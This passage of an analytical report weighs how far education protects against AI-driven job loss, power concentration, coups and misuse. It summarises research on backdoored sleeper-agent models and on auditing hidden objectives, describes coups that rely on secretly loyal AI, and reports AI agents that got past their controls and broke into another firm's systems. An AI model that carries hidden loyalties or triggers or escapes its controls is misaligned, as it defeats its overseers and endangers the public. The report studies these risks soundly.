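4. Schooling does not give that power back.

If all four are true, a country could educate everyone well and still come under the control of whoever owns the machines. Its schools might then decline, because the people who fund them would no longer benefit from doing so.

### Why factory owners wanted schools

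Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that European industrialists supported mass schooling out of self-interest. Early in the Industrial Revolution, industrialists had little use for mass schooling. As late as 1841, fewer than 5 per cent of working men in England had jobs that strictly required them to read. But as owners bought more machines, each new machine added less profit unless there were also more skilled workers to use it. Eventually an owner could gain more from a better-educated workforce than from another machine.

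Galor and Moav give two reasons why owners who wanted skilled workers also wanted the state to teach every child. First, each additional pound spent on teaching one person adds less skill than the pound before, so a school budget produces more skill when it covers many children. Second, poor families could not borrow to pay for school. Employers also had little reason to pay for it when rivals could then hire the workers, as James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, complained to a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s.

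A simplified version of Galor and Moav's model shows when owners begin to gain from paying for schools. In this version, output is √(K × H), where K is machines and H is skill, and owners and workers each receive half. Without schools H is 1, and each unit of money spent on schools adds 0.5 to it. Owners with 1 unit to invest should put it all into machines, because any spending on schools would lower output. Owners with 10 units get an output of 3.2 if they buy only machines. If they spend 4 on schools, K is 6 and H is 3, so output is 4.2. Their half rises from 1.6 to 2.1, even though they paid for all the schooling.

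Owners and workers agree about schools in this model because machines and skill make each other more productive. Galor and Moav note that if machines could replace skill more easily, workers would want higher school taxes than owners would. In the extreme case, a machine can do anything a skilled worker can, and output is K + H. With all 10 units in machines, owners earn 10 and workers earn 1. Moving 4 units into schools raises workers' income to 3 but cuts owners' income to 6. AI that did skilled work could therefore lead owners to oppose the schools that earlier owners wanted.

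The history fits the theory fairly well. British manufacturers won most of the prizes at the international exhibition of 1851 but came out ahead in only 10 of 90 classes at the Paris exhibition of 1867, and many people blamed poor technical education. Parliament took responsibility for elementary schooling in 1870, fourteen years before working-class men became the majority of voters in most industrial counties, so workers could not have forced the change through elections.

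Galor and Moav also tested the theory on the final House of Commons vote on the 1902 Education Act, which created state secondary schools. If employers' need for skill drove the reform, MPs from counties with more skilled employment should have been more likely to support it. They were, even after allowing for average income and the number of religious nonconformists, who objected to the role the Act gave the Church of England. But party mattered far more. Conservatives voted 155 to 3 for the Act and Liberals 98 to 19 against it, with many abstentions on both sides. When Galor and Moav allowed for party, the estimated effect of skilled employment fell by more than a third, and chance became a more plausible explanation for the rest.

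They reply that counties with more skilled work were also more likely to elect Conservatives, so the same interest may have operated through the choice of party. They found no similar pattern in a vote on income tax that year. But their measure of skilled employment included shops, banks and the professions as well as engineering, so it may partly reflect middle-class voters who wanted secondary schools for their own children. The vote fits the theory but is weak evidence that employers were the cause.

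### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider what would happen if governments and companies no longer needed skilled people. They compare AGI to oil in a rentier state, where the government gains little by teaching children to read because literacy does not produce more oil. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would likewise gain little from its people's skills.

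AI could weaken a government's financial reason to fund schools. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $12,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's later earnings by $4,000 a year for forty years, of which the state takes 30 per cent in tax. Ignoring interest, the state gets back $48,000. If AI reduced the gain in earnings to $500 a year, the state would get back only $6,000. It could then improve its budget by closing schools, even though most parents would still want good schools with human teachers.

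Rich countries are a long way from this. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters of its revenue from oil. But the change could happen without everyone losing their jobs. In the models of AGI wages discussed earlier, people can go on working while labour's share of income falls towards zero, which would leave wages as a shrinking share of the income a government can tax.

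Drago and Laine also expect social mobility to stop. If AI surpassed even the most talented people, a clever child from a poor family could no longer rise by being useful to someone rich. Those who already owned land, computing power or companies would keep their position, and scholarships would do little to change who held power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond money. It distinguishes two ways people keep governments, markets and culture working in their interest. One is deliberate, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is unintended, and exists because these systems need people to run them. A state needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and officials, who interpret the rules with some common sense. It also has to avoid provoking a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because no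 society has ever been without it.

In this account, nobody has to plan the change. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and states that rely on human soldiers and administrators fear falling behind those that automate. Even ministers and chief executives might keep their titles but lose much of their control, because they would be relying on AI advice they could not assess.

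They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop building skills they expect AI to take over, before it can do so. A profession that had stopped training juniors would then depend on AI whether or not it did the work well. The fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI may be an early case, though its causes are still uncertain.

### Seizing power without many helpers

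Power could also change hands quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people seize control of a country, even one with a long democratic history. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

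Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone could hide such a loyalty in systems that an army or ministry later relies on. A few people might have sole use of AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Education protects against a coup mainly through people who refuse to help or who warn others, so it protects less when plotters need fewer people. Suppose that everyone who has to know about a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one person exposes it is 99 per cent if 500 people have to know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. Better civic education might double each person's chance to 2 per cent, but with 20 people that would raise the chance of exposure only to 33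 per cent. Schooling may also save democracies by bringing more people out to resist, but a larger crowd helps much less if the plotters command autonomous weapons than if they also have to recruit a crowd.

No state yet runs on AI, so all three works rely on arguments about incentives. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong doubted that anyone would stay in control long enough to collect the rewards, because AI capable of running a whole economy would already be dangerous and developers who understood it poorly would lose control of it. Mass schooling offers no better protection against that loss of control than against concentrated power.

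### How oil states treat their people

Oil states offer the closest evidence of what rulers do when they don't need their people's work. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that most statistical studies link resource income to worse welfare outcomes. These include lower spending on education and fewer children in secondary school, as the intelligence curse would predict.

Most of these studies, however, compare countries with the same GDP per head, which can make oil states look worse than they are. A country might have an income of $5,000 a head without oil and $15,000 with it. These studies would compare it with a country that reached $15,000 through manufacturing, which probably took decades of decent schooling. The oil state would seem to neglect its children even if it educated more of them than it would have without oil. A few studies avoid this problem and find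 that resources improve human development, but researchers have not agreed on an average effect.

An average would hide large differences between countries. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s and was extremely poor when he took power. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controls the oil money, they fell from 263 to 109.

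Oil income alone did not lead Oman to spend much on education. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country struck oil in the 1960s, thought that education caused rebellion. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget allocated 75 per cent of spending to defence and 0.8 per cent to education. Meanwhile, Marxists had come to lead a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar, and the rebels now aimed to take over the whole country. In July 1970 the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also spent more on the army, since oil income was growing fast enough to pay for both.

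Eibl and Hertog conclude that fear of revolution explains the difference. A ruler funded by oil gains little from educating people until a movement with mass support threatens to overthrow him. Schools and clinics then become a fairly cheap way to win people back. They looked for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing oil states that faced such threats with a weighted mix of countries that had previously followed a similar path but faced no such threat. Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary enrolment was on average 15 percentage points higher in the oil states than in the weighted mix. Neither separatist revolts nor threats of revolution in countries without oil had a consistent effect of this kind.

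The enrolment estimate relies on just nine threatened oil states, and the overall pattern appeared only for left-wing movements. The finding still helps explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ so much. It also partly supports the objection, because it implies that rulers who do not need people's work tend to neglect them unless they have another reason not to. In Oman that reason was fear of unrest, and AI might also remove that fear. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance to let a state predict unrest and stop it before it becomes a threat.

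A small population seems to help as well. Eibl, in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East*, observes that the Gulf's resource-rich states with few workers all built generous welfare systems, while welfare varied much more among the region's regimes with plentiful labour. A ruler with a lot of oil and few citizens can easily afford to be generous. AI could make generosity similarly affordable in many countries. If national income grew tenfold and the cost of schools stayed the same, a country that now spends 5 per cent of its income on schools could keep them for 0.5 per cent. Even a fairly selfish elite might pay that to avoid trouble. But Omanis could not vote their sultan out, however good their schools became, and people who depend on a ruler's generosity can lose it if he or his successor changes his mind.

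Norwegians both benefit from their oil wealth and control it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a free press, before it found oil in the late 1960s. Its public oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians were also well educated, so their history cannot show how much schooling contributed. It does suggest that sound institutions need to exist before the money arrives. Even then, institutions can fail, as they did in Venezuela, which was an oil-rich democracy with generous welfare spending for decades before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 and is now a dictatorship.

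AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem better or worse. It could be worse because AI might replace the human guards that even Equatorial Guinea's president needs, and because AI might keep improving, while oil eventually runs out or loses its value. It could be better because AI companies can compete, whereas an oilfield has one owner. If several companies sell similar systems, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to users, leaving less income for a ruler or company to capture. Much therefore depends on whether one developer gets far ahead of the rest.

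### Whether people have to be useful to have power

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that people lose power when nobody needs their work. Democracies spend large sums on them. Politicians are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote, and each has as many votes as the owner of an AI company.

Most pensioners no longer work, but they benefit from a system that still needs other people. Younger workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to receive one. Soldiers and civil servants accept election results, so a president who ignored one would have trouble getting them to obey. If AI systems supplied the revenue and carried out the orders, an election would bind a president only if the systems refused unlawful orders or somebody else could stop him. People who were no longer economically necessary would not become powerless at once, but they would depend on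 rules that a leader could break with less risk.

Sharing out the income from AI would prevent poverty but wouldn't fully solve the problem of concentrated power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state that taxes its people's work depends on them, whereas people who live on state payments depend on the state. Someone might hesitate to join a protest if the government could stop her income the next day. A payment protected by the constitution would be safer than one a minister could adjust, but somebody would still have to enforce the constitution.

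Schooling gives back little of the power people lose. Education gives people bargaining power by making their work more valuable and by helping them to organise, understand the law and notice when an official breaks it. AI directly threatens the value of their work. The other benefits could survive, but people without jobs cannot put pressure on employers by striking, and knowing the law helps only if there are independent courts. Similarly, the Kenyan scholarship programme made young women less deferential but not more active in politics.

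### What education could still do

The most convincing reply is that educated people can limit concentrated power while their work is still valuable. They could use their votes, unions, professional bodies and sought-after skills to win laws and ownership rules that outlast the value of those skills. Norway did things in roughly this order. But people would have to act early. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where democracy followed about two generations after autocrats invested in public education. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, two generations is far too slow, so this reply supports informing voters and officials now more than reforming primary schools.

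People who feel threatened may not use their influence to strengthen institutions. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status rather than mainly for the pay. A survey cannot show that fear of AI caused these views. If fear did cause them, people could give up on the courts and parliaments that might protect them when those institutions most needed their support.

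Governments might also keep paying for schools after schooling stopped being profitable. Galor and Moav acknowledge that Prussia and France began building public school systems well before industry needed them, for religious, military and political reasons. Paglayan likewise describes schooling as a means of securing obedience. Some of these motives would weaken, since an army of drones does not need literate recruits, but governments would still want a united and orderly population.

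This reply answers the prediction that schools will close well, but it answers the objection about power poorly, because a ruler who wants obedience can keep children in class while dropping whatever makes adults hard to govern. Schools that teach people to question authority are more likely to survive where parents can vote out a government that damages those schools. The reply therefore depends on elections that still decide who governs, and schooling alone does not create such elections.

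Finally, education increases the number of people who can run AI systems and inspect them. Galor and Moav argue that industrialists preferred schooling for everyone to schooling for a few partly because it gave them more candidates for foremen and managers. A society that wants to monitor powerful AI has a similar reason to educate many people. If only 200 people can tell whether a model has a hidden loyalty, one company might employ most of them. If 50,000 can, regulators, courts, newspapers and opposition parties can each have their own experts, and nobody can hire or intimidate them all. Drago and Laine's remedies include spreading AI itself, through systems that extend people's abilities and answer to individual users. People with good general skills would probably get more out of such systems.

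Inspectors need advanced training, so broad education helps here mostly by supplying recruits. Inspectors also need access. A company can refuse to let outsiders examine its models, and a government can declare its military systems secret. More schooling would not have given the wrongly accused Dutch parents the files they needed. A country with 500 trained inspectors and a legal right of entry is probably safer than one with 50,000 and no such right. AI may also take over much of the inspection, in which case it matters who controls that AI.

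## Why education does little against deliberate misuse

Misuse might need only one person with a grievance and access to a capable system, whereas even a coup that relies on AI needs a few well-placed people. A few people have always wanted to do enormous damage, but most of them lacked the skill. If AI supplies the skill, a society's safety depends more on what those few can do and less on how most people behave, which is what education mainly changes.

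### Averages and extremes

Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack, each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and a single success would be a catastrophe. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 99.4 per cent. If better education dissuaded a fifth of them, the chance would still be 98.3 per cent. If a safeguard instead cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.05 per cent, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 5 per cent. Education alone would have to dissuade 99 of the 100 to do as well.

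| Chance that each attempt succeeds | At least one success with 100 attackers | At least one success with 80 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 55.2% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 3.9% |

The safeguard does better here because it is so strong. A safeguard that cut each attempt's chance of success by only a fifth, to 4 per cent, would also leave a 98.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on the factual claim that some safeguards can make attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed, while education cannot make attackers a hundred times rarer. This is plausible when every attacker has to get past the same safeguard, since teachers have to persuade people one at a time and never persuade everyone. Education still reduces the risk when the safeguard is strong. In the bottom row of the table, dissuading a fifth of the attackers removes about a fifth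 of the remaining risk.

The example assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If all the attackers copied one plan that worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance of catastrophe would be 5 per cent whether there were 100 attackers or 80, so education would not reduce the risk. The example also assumes that education does not make the remaining attackers more capable. If it raised their chance of success from 5 to 6.25 per cent, the remaining 80 would have as many successes, on average, as the original 100.

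Education matters much more when harm is the sum of many small acts. If a fifth of credit-card thieves gave up and the rest stole no more than before, the public would lose a fifth less money. Schooling seems to reduce ordinary crime. Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti (2004) used changes in American school-leaving laws to estimate that raising average schooling by one year cut arrests by about 11 per cent.

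### Education and political violence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians called for more schooling in poor countries to prevent terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) found little reason to think this would work. They compared fighters from the Lebanese Shiite movement Hezbollah who died between 1982 and 1994 with other Lebanese people of similar age. Of the fighters whose schooling they could establish, 47 per cent had attended secondary school or university, compared with 38 per cent of the population.

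The data are limited. They came from biographies in Hezbollah's own newspaper, which gave the schooling of only 78 fighters. Many of the men had died attacking military posts, which not everyone would call terrorism. Once Krueger and Malečková allowed for where the fighters had lived, the link with schooling was too weak to rule out chance. Nothing in the comparison suggests that schooling prevents violence, though it does not show that schooling causes it either.

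Terrorists are often well educated, perhaps because recruiters can pick the most capable volunteers. A Hamas leader told a United Nations relief worker that his group's biggest problem was choosing among the young men who wanted suicide missions. A group with more volunteers than missions can carry out as many attacks as before even if the number of volunteers falls by a fifth. It also needs very few people. Krueger and Malečková put Hezbollah's militants at about 3 in every 10,000 Lebanese of the relevant age, so schooling could have made nearly everyone else more peaceful without preventing an attack.

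Schooling seems to do more against violence that needs many participants than against violence that needs few. Østby, Urdal and Dupuy (2018), in *Does Education Lead to Pacification?*, reviewed 42 statistical studies of education and political violence. They concluded that more schooling at every level reduces most forms of armed conflict, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018). They found no studies of whether the content or quality of schooling matters. A rebel army needs thousands of recruits and may run short if most young men have better options, but a cell of five people can still find its members. If AI lets small groups do what once took an army, schooling will prevent less of the violence.

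What people study seems to matter as well as how long they study. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog (2007) considered four explanations for why so many violent Islamists had trained as engineers: a historical accident that spread through friendships, recruiters' demand for technical skill, a mindset that suits Islamism, and the poor conditions engineers faced in Islamic countries. They thought a combination of the last two most likely. *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, an article in Maclean's, gives their later estimate that engineers are 14 times as common among known Islamist extremists as chance would predict. In a later book, also called *Engineers of jihad*, they report that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where humanities and social science students are prominent. This is evidence against the idea that violent groups simply want technical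 skill, since left-wing groups would presumably want it too.

These figures describe only extremists whom the researchers could identify. Nearly all engineers are harmless. If one person in a million became a violent extremist, and engineers did so at 14 times that rate, only 14 in every million engineers would become extremists. A country that trained fewer engineers would lose many possible defenders for each attacker it avoided.

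### Training people to resist phishing

Education could also help potential victims protect themselves. The best evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals send messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers often send staff harmless imitations of these messages and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Trained staff fell for simulated phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than staff who saw only an error page after clicking. It made no clear difference how recently staff had taken the compulsory annual security course. The wording of the email mattered far more; the least convincing one fooled under 2 per cent of staff, and the most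 convincing about 30 per cent. Few people studied the training page, and more than half of the visits to it ended within ten seconds.

Other large trials were no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned training to 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Neither lectures nor interactive exercises significantly changed how often they clicked on or reported phishing messages. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months. The half who saw a voluntary training page after failing a test took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while the other half took 2,155. Many of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so it may have made them less careful.

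People may fall for phishing even when they know how to recognize it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a study of 4,554 employees, found that training reduced later mistakes, but a reminder with no teaching in it worked just as well. The researchers concluded that people fall for phishing mainly because they are not paying attention.

The most favourable result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. Staff who failed a test and then had training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat unsafe actions. That figure means little without a comparison with similar people who failed and had no training. If everyone had a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any message, 90 per cent of those who clicked on one would avoid the next without having learned anything. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*,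 Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tracked 19,341 university employees through 17 rounds of tests. People who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else, and most of that gap arose because some people were consistently more careless than others.

The value of a small improvement depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose 1,000 employees receive a phishing message, and training cuts the share who fall for it from 14 to 12 per cent. That spares 20 people, which matters if each would have lost their savings. But if the attacker needs only one stolen password to get into the company's whole network, reducing the number of victims from 140 to 120 does not protect the company.

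The same arithmetic can help defenders. If each of 100 recipients has a 5 per cent chance of quickly reporting a message, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent, and the security team can then delete it from every inbox. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month study, about a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 per cent of cases somebody reported a message before anyone clicked, though training did not significantly improve this. Automatic warnings helped much more than training. In Lain and colleagues' study, staff who saw a short warning above a suspicious message clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for staff who saw none.

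### Fraud and faked voices

Training has worked better against fraud on individuals, at least when people practise. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) describes a trial with 27,162 mobile money users in Uganda. Half could play an audio game over an ordinary phone, in which they met realistic scams and chose how to respond. The game taught them to stop and check through a trusted channel before acting. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports that the share who lost money to fraud fell by 1.4 percentage points, to 5.7 per cent.

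That is a cut of about a fifth. In the catastrophe example, education reduced the number of attackers by the same proportion and hardly changed the outcome, but here the cut means a fifth fewer victims. The users reported their own losses, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Text messages with similar advice did not help people who had not played the game. The game also required no reading, so its success is better evidence for practising a specific routine than for general schooling.

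Warnings alone have had mixed results. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) found no significant effect when a Danish bank sent a message about fraud to its customers over 40, though it covered only 247 cases of fraud. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) found that letters to Americans who had already lost money to postal scams cut the share who responded to another by five percentage points over four months. People who know they have been cheated have more reason to read such a letter. *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022), an American survey experiment, found that short online lessons made people less susceptible to fraud, but the effect lasted for three months only if they received a reminder.

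Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice or a manager's face, and teaching people to spot flaws in the fakes is unlikely to work for long. Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) played real and artificial speech to 529 people, who recognised the artificial clips 73 per cent of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly, and voice software has improved much since.

Knowing that convincing fakes exist can still help if it changes what people do. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes of his colleagues. He had been suspicious of the first message, but the call reassured him. A rule against making large payments without first calling a known number would have protected the firm, however good the fakes were. Families can do the same when a "grandson"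 calls to ask for bail money. The Ugandan game taught this routine, which needs very little schooling.

### A wider supply of defenders

Education probably does more against serious attacks by producing people who can defend the systems that everyone uses. An engineer who fixes a flaw in widely used software makes attacks less likely to succeed, even against people who have never heard of the flaw. In the catastrophe example, such engineers would help move the world from the top row of the table towards the bottom.

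Not all defenders have to be security specialists. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door someone had hidden in a free program used by computers around the world, and raised the alarm before the back door had spread widely. The more people have the knowledge and curiosity to investigate such an oddity, the more likely it is that one of them will. But Freund was an expert programmer, and general schooling alone would not have been enough.

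It is hard to say how many more defenders the world needs. ISC2, which sells qualifications in computer security, put the worldwide shortage at 4.8 million people in 2024, but it has a financial interest in a high figure, and employers may want more staff than they would pay for. AI can also do a growing share of the work for both attackers and defenders. Training defenders gives a few future attackers useful skills, but defenders should greatly outnumber them and can share their fixes with everyone.

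### AI that acts against its makers' intentions

AI may cause harm without a human attacker if a system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, perhaps because training rewarded it for seeming to do well. A user's schooling makes little difference to this danger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared and then to misbehave, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Before the cue appeared, even a well-educated user would have seen no sign of the problem.

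Specialists with access to the model can do better. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only send the model messages, much as the public does, and failed. Its members were also researchers, so access mattered at least as much as expertise.

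Users can limit the damage by not giving an AI agent access to their bank account, and they can report strange behaviour. But a fault in a popular model reaches all its users at once, and only the developer can correct it. The most useful education for this problem is therefore advanced training for researchers who study how models work and fail. Better primary schools might produce such researchers too late, but retraining physicists, mathematicians or programmers would take a few years at most.

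## Education compared with laws, institutions and technical safeguards

Each of the dangers described so far has a remedy other than schooling. A safeguard built into a model can stop an attacker whom education failed to dissuade, and a monthly payment can support a clerk who has lost her job whether or not she retrains. The main advantage of such remedies is that fewer people have to change what they do. A government has to influence thousands of schools and millions of pupils to raise a country's foundational skills, but governments could make the most capable AI models safer by influencing perhaps a dozen companies.

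The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that whoever is responsible does the job competently.

| Response | Harm it addresses | How soon it works | Who has to change | Against a determined opponent | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better schools | Slow adoption, lost earnings, weak public oversight | 12 years or more | Teachers, then most of the population | Weak | Elections and jobs in which skills count |
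| Adult training | Job loss, over-reliance on AI, fraud | Months to a few years | People who enrol | Weak | Earlier schooling, jobs to move into |
| AI regulation | Unsafe models, concealed incidents | Years to pass, weeks to use | A few dozen developers | Fairly strong where the law applies | Inspectors, courts, whistleblowers |
| Taxes on AI | Falling public revenue | A few years | AI sellers and cloud companies | Moderate | Auditors, agreement between countries |
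| Income support | Poverty after job loss | Weeks, once a law exists | Government | Weak if rulers can stop the payments | Tax revenue, voters who defend it |
| Competition law | Concentrated ownership | About five years a case | The largest companies | Moderate | Economists, judges |
| Independent evaluation | Dangers that developers miss or hide | Weeks to months a model | Developers | Strong only with a legal right of entry | Specialists, law |
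| Technical safeguards | Misuse, coups, AI that acts against its makers' intentions | Months | Developers | Strong until someone removes them or steals the model | Evaluation, law |

Schools work slowly and do badly against determined opponents, but they address a wider range of harms than any other response in the table. They also educate many of the people the other responses need.

### How long a school reform takes to reach the workforce

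If people work for 45 years and each age group is the same size, newcomers replace one worker in 45 every year. After t years, a reform has reached (t − d)/45 of the workforce, where d is the delay before its first pupils start work. The delay is roughly zero for a reform that improves the education of everyone now leaving school or university, but for one that begins with six-year-olds it is at least 12 years, and about 16 for those who go to university.

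| Years from now | Reform that reaches every leaver | Reform that starts at age six |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 0% |
| 10 | 22% | 0% |
| 20 | 44% | 18% |
| 30 | 67% | 40% |
| 45 | 100% | 73% |

AI is changing much faster. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that doubling continued, AI would reach 90,000 hours, roughly the number of working hours in a 45-year career, in about three and a half years. By then the faster of the two reforms would have reached only 8 per cent of workers.

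The growth rate is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The task lengths are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but growth is so fast that an error of that size would move the date by only about four months.

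It is much less clear that the trend will continue, or that it describes ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That suggests a task length of around three hours, compared with 27 on METR's tasks. If the gap stayed at a factor of nine, AI's performance on real work would lag its performance on METR's tasks by less than a year, so the gap alone would not give schools much more time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the delay would keep growing.

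Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will affect jobs. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate virtually all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. For example, a model that could run a hospital's records would still need approval from the hospital's lawyers, insurers and staff.

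The value of school reform as preparation for transformative AI depends heavily on how long the transition lasts. Suppose it is equally likely to last 5, 15 or 40 years. By the end of the transition, a reform for all school leavers would on average have reached 44 per cent of workers, and a reform starting at age six would have reached 23 per cent. If the chances are instead 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the averages fall to 26 and 8 per cent, and about three-quarters of that 8 per cent comes from the one-in-ten chance of a 40-year transition. Someone who expects a short transition might still want to improve primary schools, but could not count on those schools to prepare society for it.

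Adult education can reach current workers without waiting for school leavers to replace them. A programme that trained 2.2 per cent of workers each year would reach as many people as a school reform covering all leavers, and one that trained 10 per cent would cover about half the workforce in five years. However, a short course is no substitute for twelve years of good teaching, and the results of retraining so far come from small programmes in good job markets.

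### Regulators and inspectors

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents, began only on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information less than four weeks later, on 29 August. Some concerned the security and outside testing of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

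If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also order changes and, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, have the model withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Education gives nobody these powers. Well-informed customers can stop buying a product, but they cannot make its developer hand over test results.

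The power to order a model's withdrawal probably matters more than the fine. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the expected cost would be €750 million, which it might accept if early release would bring in €1 billion. An order to stop selling the model would also take away that €1 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), predicting more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

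Strong legal powers are of little use without people who can apply them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. National governments are further behind. Gao reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

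The public has a limited role in enforcing the Act. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about certain AI systems, but they must give a name and contact details. According to Help Net Security, this channel does not cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Reports about those duties come from firms that build products on the models and from insiders, who can stay anonymous. Botero and colleagues argue that officials behave better when many citizens complain, but this applies only weakly to general-purpose models, where one engineer who recognises and reports a danger may contribute more to enforcement than thousands of alert users.

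Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, cover many of the harms that ordinary people could notice. The EU has postponed most of those rules to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Voters who followed the subject could have objected, but few did so loudly enough to affect the decision.

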